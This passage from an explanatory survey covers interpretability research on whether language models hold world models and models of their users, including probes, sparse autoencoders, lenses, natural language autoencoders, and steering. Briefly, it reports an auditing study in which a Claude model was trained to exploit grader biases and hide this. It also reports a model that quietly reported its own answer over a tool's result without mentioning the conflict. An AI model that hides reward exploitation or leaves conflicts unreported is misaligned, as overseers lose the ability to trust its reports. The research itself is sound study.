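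In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello networks of several designs to output the board. The output boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of next moves. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves, which are all a network immediately needs to predict the next move.

### Taxis that lose their place

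In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random wandering. The next turns they predicted were legal almost 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

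The implied maps were much worse. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a far better map, so occasional errors didn't explain these flaws. Forcing detours by replacing 10% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest cut the shortest-route network's valid journeys from 99% to 6%.

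Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection near its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn for the new location, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

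Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's errors to a failure to track the taxi's location. The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap, which is called superposition. The signal for the current intersection weakens on long journeys that are still far from the destination, a kind of journey that was very rare in training. An overlapping pattern can then become stronger than the correct one, and the network picks a turn that is legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The failure to track location thus explains a good part of the network's errors, though the matching score is still well short of 1.

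The original conclusion looks better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections to the same standard in one and 17% in the other. Failing to read a map doesn't prove there is none, as the search for black and white discs in Othello shows. But these networks also do much worse when they meet detours, and the simplest explanation is that they learned to produce excellent routes without learning much of the map. In the random-walk network, by contrast, the map reconstructed from the network's behaviour was worse than the one found inside it. Richens and colleagues had warned that an agent may have a good model and still act badly on it.

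### Orbits with and without gravity

Vafa and colleagues did something similar with planets in a 2025 study. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The search instead produced a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that was a cosine of a cosine. It found the correct law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

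Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this poorly, and its internal map showed a circular orbit as four smeared clusters. Without a reliable measure of distance, a network can't compute gravity.

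Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With a long stretch of orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Kepler did. When restricted to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. Both methods can predict an orbit, but Newton's laws need only the current position and the one before it to work out the next, so restricting the network to recent positions favours them.

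### People as part of the surroundings

Few of Richens and colleagues' assumptions hold for people. Nobody can repeatedly put a person back in the same state, and a chatbot or a camera observes only part of what someone's actions depend on. No theorem so far guarantees that a system which predicts people well contains a model of them.

A weaker conclusion does apply to predicting people. If a person would act differently in two situations, a system that correctly predicts both actions must differ internally between them. To predict where a person will look for keys that someone else has moved, the system has to track something that varies with where the person believes the keys are. To predict which of two gambles a person will take, it has to track whatever influences the choice, whether or not that influence is rational.

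A system needs to model its surroundings only as far as its predictions require. Suppose two people are standing at a kerb, one nervous of the traffic and the other waiting for a friend. A system that predicts only the next two seconds can treat them alike, since both will stay where they are, but one that predicts what they will do when the friend appears across the road must distinguish them. Even then, it need not represent nervousness or friendship. It might track some mixture of posture and glances that has no name. Researchers who looked only for familiar concepts could miss it, just as researchers studying a model trained on Othello games at first missed that it represented the discs as "mine" and "yours".

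## How are a network's inner states read, and how is it shown that the network uses them?

At each layer, a chatbot's residual stream holds several thousand unlabeled numbers per token. To learn whether some of these numbers track a person, researchers have to interpret them and then show that the network uses the information they describe. The tools for interpreting them range from a single weighted sum to a second language model that writes whole paragraphs. Tools that can express more can also produce more descriptions that the numbers don't support.

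### Linear probes

A linear probe reads one property that researchers choose in advance. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, save the activation vector h from one layer, and fit weights w and an offset b in the formula

p = σ(w·h + b)

so that p comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the probe learns, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

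In a toy example, a chatbot's activations consist of just two numbers. Two conversations with children give (3, 1) and (6, 4), and two with adults give (1, 3) and (4, 6). Neither number separates the groups by itself, but the first minus the second is 2 for both children and −2 for both adults. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 therefore outputs 0.88 for the children and 0.12 for the adults. For a new conversation at (5, 4), it outputs 0.73, which means the user is probably a child.

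A probe can also succeed by computing the property itself. For example, a large, flexible probe trained to identify nouns could memorise that "dog" is a noun, because the activations almost certainly encode which word it is. A high score would therefore not show that the network represents grammar.

To test whether a probe was merely memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They assumed that a probe could do well on these control tasks only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones.

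The assumption may be wrong. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74% of the random tags right, compared with about 94% of the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. If activations encode which word is present, they also contain some information about a random tag tied to that word.

Shuffling the labels across whole sequences is a stricter control because it breaks the link to individual words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small networks that track parity, a property with two equally likely values. Probes scored at least 99.97% on the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% on the shuffled ones, about what guessing would give.

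Neither control protects against shortcuts. A probe for "child" that really reads "playground" will pass both.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds its own list of features by rewriting each activation as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training needs no labels and favours sums that come close to h while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

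The method relies on superposition, though researchers disagree about how extensive it is. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.74) is twice the second direction, so the second feature has a value of 2 and the other two are zero. Three features can share two numbers in this way if they are rarely active together.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. The sum is also approximate. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, gave reconstructions with a normalised squared error of 0.21, where 0 is perfect. SAEs may not help when researchers already know what they want to read. *Why Linear Interpretability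 Works* (2026) reports that, in recent evaluations, SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks.

### Decoders that answer questions

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) describes doing this with 16,732 examples. For each example, the researchers gave the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They saved the activations and had another model write questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then trained a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to give those answers when it received the activations in place of text.

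Activations at the word "pirate" carry the word itself, so the decoder could answer by copying it. Pan and colleagues therefore often supplied only the activations from the sky question, where attention had carried some information about the instruction. On questions about facts linked to a subject, the decoder outperformed linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points.

A decoder trained to answer fluently may only be guessing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar decoders and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by ten points. When the researchers asked one decoder about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an invented story about users choosing a memorable code.

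*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the decoder only a question and a short list of concepts. An encoder produces the list by reducing each activation to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its selection to a particular answer. The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target model processes a passage, and the decoder predicts the next words from the concepts. The decoder then trains on questions about what the target model assumes. With enough training text, it roughly matched a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations.

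Researchers can look up the concepts behind each answer. When the target model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, the decoder cited legal liability instead, and concepts labelled with liability were active. Huang and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the concepts might have been active without affecting the refusal. The labels can also be cryptic. In one case, the model took the user to be a man, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

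### The Jacobian lens

A language model turns its final activations into words with the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the last layer's residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It works quite well in late layers and poorly in early ones, because the skipped layers change how the stream encodes information.

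The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of rates. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final stream changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they compute the average

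J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts, over token positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might produce some time in the future. They then read an activation with

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the results gives a list of words that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say.

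Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates what a direction in the activations stands for from how the network uses it in one prompt. For example, in a question about legs, a small push along a direction that stands for spiders might raise the score of "eight" by 3 and of "spider" by 1. In a sentence about webs, the same push might raise "silk" by 3 and "spider" by 1. A Jacobian from either prompt alone would rank "eight" or "silk" first. Averaged over ten prompts in which the network uses the direction differently, "spider" would stay at 1 while "eight" and "silk" would fall to 0.3, so "spider" would rank first.

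Each word also has its own direction, which researchers can use to change activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small change in this direction raises the word's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

An online tutorial, *J-Space* (2026), compares the two lenses on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26, shortly before "eight". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list for the next three layers, before words for body parts replaced it. The J-lens's advantage was less clear in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), where it found a hidden answer in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

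J-lens lists are mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. The lens works best for concepts that fit in a single token, so "afraid of the traffic" would have to show up in pieces, and it may miss anything the model cannot easily put into words. Results also depend on which words researchers look for. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a readout modelled on Anthropic's had a median AUC of 0.531, barely above chance, when predicting a specially trained model's behaviour. A wider word list reached 0.717.

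### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces a paragraph of text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

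loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to closer reconstructions.

This scheme does not require readable English. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. After this stage alone, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and later training raises that to between 60 and 80%.

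NLAs can reveal information that a model has but fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a book's historical period, an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age group. The model did better when reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself, with almost every phrasing of the questions.

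But the descriptions contain many falsehoods. An NLA reading a text about Korean historical records may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. For Anthropic's NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were (figures quoted in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner, 2026). These figures cover claims that can be checked against the text. Claims about what the model was considering can't be checked directly and may be no more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

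A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can misdescribe an activation and still contain enough information to pick it out. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing" for activations about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor would learn that association and rebuild the activations well.

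Zhang and Turner gave an NLA a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variation, against 70% for a normal NLA, so the reconstruction score doesn't usefully distinguish the two. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word matters most for reconstruction. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were accurate, far below the share for Anthropic's, so the size of the problem may depend on the model and the amount of training.

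More training doesn't reliably improve descriptions of a network's activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that it makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding checkable true ones during a short final stage of training, but the descriptions became vague when they applied the reward throughout. Simpler tools can also read some properties better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an independent system of the same type whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

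NLAs also require a lot of computation. Reading one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. The main training stage for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing game. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that grade chatbots during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of those biases and hide this, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the single motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, while agents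 without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive.

That is an improvement, though most audits still failed. The researchers had also picked a layer where earlier work had located the hidden motive. When they trained NLAs at a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

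### Why a readable state may be unused

All these methods show what information an observer can find in an activation, but the network may not use that information, just as the invented pedestrian predictor did not use height. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused state to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a real example from a vision model that counts objects. Probes could accurately read the count from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers hold pieces of evidence that the network has yet to add up,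 and that by the final layer it has moved the total to the position from which it answers, leaving a copy at the objects' positions.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap inside a single probe. They told the Gemma model to answer factual questions wrongly, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They used an SAE to rank features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

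When removing the shared features changed the model's answer, it was nearly always from "True" to "False". The features influenced the answer, but removing them did not make the model more honest, and they did not act as the switch between truth and lies that the probe's name might suggest.

A network can also fail to act on something it represents well. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could read from a language model's activations which of two events causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect this.

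### Patching, steering and ablation

Researchers change a network's activations in three main ways, and we can show all three with the two-number chatbot. One of its conversations with an adult has the activation (4, 6), and the probe's direction is (1, −1).

- Patching replaces the activation with one from another input. Putting in (6, 4) from a conversation with a child tests whether the chatbot now recommends children's films.
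- Steering adds a multiple of a direction: h + αw. With α = 2, (4, 6) + 2 × (1, −1) = (6, 4), and the probe's reading rises from 0.12 to 0.88.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction: h − (h·w / w·w)w. For (4, 6), h·w is −2 and w·w is 2, so the result is (5, 5). The child's (6, 4) also becomes (5, 5), so the chatbot can no longer tell these two conversations apart.

If the films change as expected, the chatbot uses this part of its activations. If only the probe's reading changes, we have learned about the probe but have not shown that the chatbot uses this part.

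In this tiny example, patching and steering produce the same activation. In a real model, where an activation has thousands of numbers, patching also copies everything else about the other conversation, such as its topic and tone. Steering is more selective, but strong steering can produce activations that the network never normally has, so any odd behaviour may just be a result of damage. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of steering equally strongly in a random direction, and check that the output still makes sense. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, every answer remained a valid "True" or "False".

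Ablation can fail to reveal that a network uses a property, because the network may hold the same information along several directions and removing one leaves the others. *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* makes this objection. One can train a new probe after the ablation, and if it still finds the property, the ablation was incomplete.

NLAs allow this kind of test to be run by editing a plain-English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about grabbing a carrot, and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the steered model ended the line with "mouse"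 or "house". The description had therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, although it also quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

### Swapping one thought for another

The most extensive tests of this kind use the J-lens. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues write the activation as

h = a × (spider direction) + b × (ant direction) + everything else

and exchange a and b. This weakens one concept, strengthens the other by the same amount and leaves the remainder alone.

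In the simplest case, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens list. When the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby directions, the model answered "Rugby". The swap would not have changed the answer if these directions only reflected the model's choice without affecting it. The result is not very surprising, since the lens looks for patterns that lead to words.

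The spider test goes further, because neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model continues with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider". When the researchers swap the internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the answer becomes "6". The model evidently identifies the animal first and then uses that to find the number of legs. In 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

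Gurnee and colleagues made swaps at different depths to test whether the spider direction already contains a trace of "8", which would let the swap change the answer directly. Swaps of the middle step, the animal, took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which fits the network identifying the animal first and the number of legs second.

They also compared the lens with ordinary probes. The J-lens directions typically account for only 10 to 15% of a probe direction for a hidden middle step. Swapping only that part changed 61% of answers to the expected ones, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. The remainder's effect dropped to 6% when they also held the J-lens part fixed, so most of what the probe had found played little part in the answer.

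The model can use one pattern for several tasks. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changes its answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. But swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They failed mostly where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, as with small numbers. The model may handle those concepts elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

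A network can use a state for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked. When they swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used some other record of the language for that task. Testing only one task would have made the "Spanish" pattern seem either unused or essential, depending on the task chosen.

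Ablation supports this division of labour. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

### Tracing the steps

Circuit tracing tries to identify the steps by which "spider" affects "8". It lists the features that are active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show the strongest influences.

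Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to explain odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it to do a sum with a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" became active at the tool's result. Both features influenced the model's answer, the first more strongly.

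The arrows are calculated from the same kind of rates as the J-lens, but for one prompt. In a simple version, a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by how fast the output changes with it. Suppose the feature "ends in 91" has strength 4, and each unit raises the score of 491 relative to 492 by 0.5, so it contributes 2. "Ends in 92" has strength 3, and each unit lowers the relative score by 0.3, so it contributes −0.9. The total of 1.1 favours 491. This calculation assumes that the effect stays proportional to the feature's strength down to zero. A real network doesn't guarantee that, so researchers still need to remove the feature and check the effect.

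The order in which states appear can also show the steps of a computation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching confirmed that each number affected the result at those depths. These results show which intermediate values the model computes and when, but not how it adds 4 and 17.

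An attribution graph also covers only one prompt and one output. It leaves out anything its features fail to capture, and someone has to decide which weak arrows to omit.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An account of a network's steps reaches the top rung of the ladder if it predicts what the network will do next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested something close to this for three of the reading tools. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

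They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also consult an SAE, an NLA or a question-answering decoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely linked the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

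Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents alter activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agents were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against circuit tracing or swaps. It does suggest that reading activations, even when they are translated into fluent English, adds little to a careful reading of the conversation for predicting what the model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations may contain little information about that.

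The table gives the highest rung that each method can support without help from the others.

| Method | Highest rung | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1. Readout | Learns the property itself, or reads something correlated with it |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1. Readout | Misses features; the names are guesses |
| Question-answering decoder | 1. Readout | Guesses a likely answer from the question |
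| J-lens list | 1. Readout | Misses what has no single word; shows words that the task doesn't use |
| NLA description | 1. Readout | Invents details, even when the reconstruction is good |
| Patching, steering, ablation | 2. Use | Damages the network, changes too much at once, or misses a backup route |
| Circuit tracing, checked by interventions | 3. Steps, for one output | Leaves out weak links and unnamed features; may not hold for other prompts |
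| Forecasts from the traced steps, on fresh inputs | 4. Prediction | Succeeds because the new inputs resemble the old ones |

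## Does a chatbot form a picture of the person it is talking to?

In 2024 Chen and colleagues looked in LLaMa2Chat-13B for a user model, meaning internal states that track properties of the person the chatbot is talking to. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, by team members Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), illustrates the question with Portuguese, where many adjectives take different forms for men and women. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Something inside the system seemed to have changed, and it might have been a record of the user's gender.

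Real conversations are rarely labelled with the user's age or income, so the team had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to predict the trait from LLaMa2Chat's activations. One set of probes used activations recorded after the researchers had added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". These probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. The other set used activations from the end of the user's own message, before an added sentence could prompt the model to infer the trait, and was still right 91% to 96% of the time.

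The team then built a dashboard that displayed the readings beside the chat and let people change them. Early users were very interested, though five felt some discomfort, and seeing the readings made people trust the chatbot less. Changing a reading steered the model's activations, which could alter what the chatbot stated as fact as well as its tone. In one example, someone in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii for a holiday. When the socioeconomic setting is "middle", the chatbot answers that plenty of airlines offer direct or connecting flights, but when the setting is "low", it answers that unfortunately there are no direct flights.

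### From cue to user model to reply

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several open models using causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cue on the reply into two links. They first varied the user in the conversation and measured how the probe's reading changed. They then edited the activations and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. Both links held in every model they tested. Editing the user model had the same effects on the replies as stating the trait in the prompt. When they raised the socioeconomic reading gradually, the prices of the items the models suggested also changed gradually.

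If a cue changes the user model, and the user model changes the reply, then the cue can affect the reply through the user model. But the cue can also affect the reply through simple associations between words, so these two links don't show how much of its ordinary effect depends on the user model. For example, hints of childhood might raise the share of children's films in a chatbot's recommendations from 10% to 60%. Researchers could leave the hints in place but hold the user model at its neutral value. If the share then fell to 45%, the user model would account for 15 of the 50 percentage points, and the other 35 would have come through other routes.

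Yan and colleagues' deletions in the film experiment were a rough test of this kind. They clearly weakened the shift in only some of the models, either because the user model matters more in those models or because the deletion was less complete in the others.

### Wealthy users and wealthy words

Viégas and Wattenberg raised an objection to their own team's work. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe outputs "wealthy". It may be detecting a trait of the user, or only a word that tends to occur in rich people's conversations.

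Researchers tested whether a probe for the user's income registers the user or only expensive words. They compared "I have a Kia car" with "George told me his friend has a Kia car", and did the same for other brands up to Rolls-Royce. A detector of expensive words should respond to the brand equally in both sentences, while a model of the user should respond much more to it in the first, since the car of George's friend is hardly evidence about the user's income. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which is harder to interpret because a father's wealth is evidence about his child's. They concluded that the probe does register the user.

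These sentences are evidence that the probe doesn't respond to the brand alone. It could still be responding to "I have" next to an expensive brand, although connecting a possession with its owner is part of modeling a user.

The probes' high accuracies also don't settle whether a chatbot forms a picture of the person it is talking to. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the role-played conversations, using no language model and only short strings of words and letters as input. It recovered the traits about as well as the probes did.

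| Trait | Words and letters alone | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Garg treats the score from words alone as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

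(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For gender this gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but the fraction means very little when the floor is so close to 1. The floor is high because the models playing the users wrote the conversations to display the trait, so any classifier could detect it from the wording. The word classifier also relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90.

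Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Other probing studies did much better under the same analysis. Probes trained to tell true from false statements about the sizes of numbers were also 0.97 accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while a classifier based on wording scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues have one result of this more persuasive kind. Their probes, trained only on role-played conversations, predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. The style of a role-playing model can't explain that result, but the topics that men and women write about still could, and Garg's floors cover only the role-played conversations. Garg's criticism also doesn't apply to the steering results, since a word classifier has no influence on the replies. However, steering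 along a direction for "luxury vocabulary" might also produce more expensive recommendations, so we can't tell from steering alone whether the direction represents the person or the words.

### Probes that have never seen a stereotype

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, built the distinction between the user and other people into the training data. They wrote 2,500 short messages in which users state their gender, race and class outright and also mention someone with different traits, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". To do well, a probe has to attach "rich" to the neighbour and "poor" to the user. Another 500 messages contained ordinary questions and coding tasks with no personal information. A quarter of all messages were not in English.

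On four open models with between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters, the probes reached AUCs above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for the smallest. These scores alone prove little, because a phrase like "I'm poor" is easy to detect. A more interesting test applied the same probes to users who gave only a name or an occupation. The probes' training messages didn't link names or jobs to groups, so any such association had to come from the language model.

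In the French model Magistral, the probes recovered the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989 and the race most associated with a surname with an AUC of 0.984. For occupations, the gender reading followed the actual share of women in each US occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

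Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used an older survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. They checked whether the model's activations put pairs of items in the same order as the survey did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the order matched for 80% of pairs on gender and race and 68% on class, compared with 50% by chance. For the class associations of music and clothes, the match was close to chance.

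This is much better evidence for a user model than the accuracies on role-played conversations, because a classifier that had only learned to spot "I'm a woman" couldn't infer gender from a name. A version of the Rolls-Royce question remains, since a user's remark that her neighbour is a nurse might also change the gender reading. Training the probes to ignore the neighbour's stated traits makes this less likely, but they might still respond to a trait that the neighbour's job only suggests.

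The researchers also tested GPT-5's behaviour. It declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. When its stored memory instead listed the user's favourite sports and it had to choose between two occupations, it recommended the stereotypically male one in 83% of cases after male-associated sports and 63% after female-associated ones. GPT-5's weights are not public, so this evidence is behavioural. Gender may link the sport to the job, or the model may associate boxing directly with firefighting, much as a model may associate playgrounds with children's films.

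### When stereotypes outweigh what the user says

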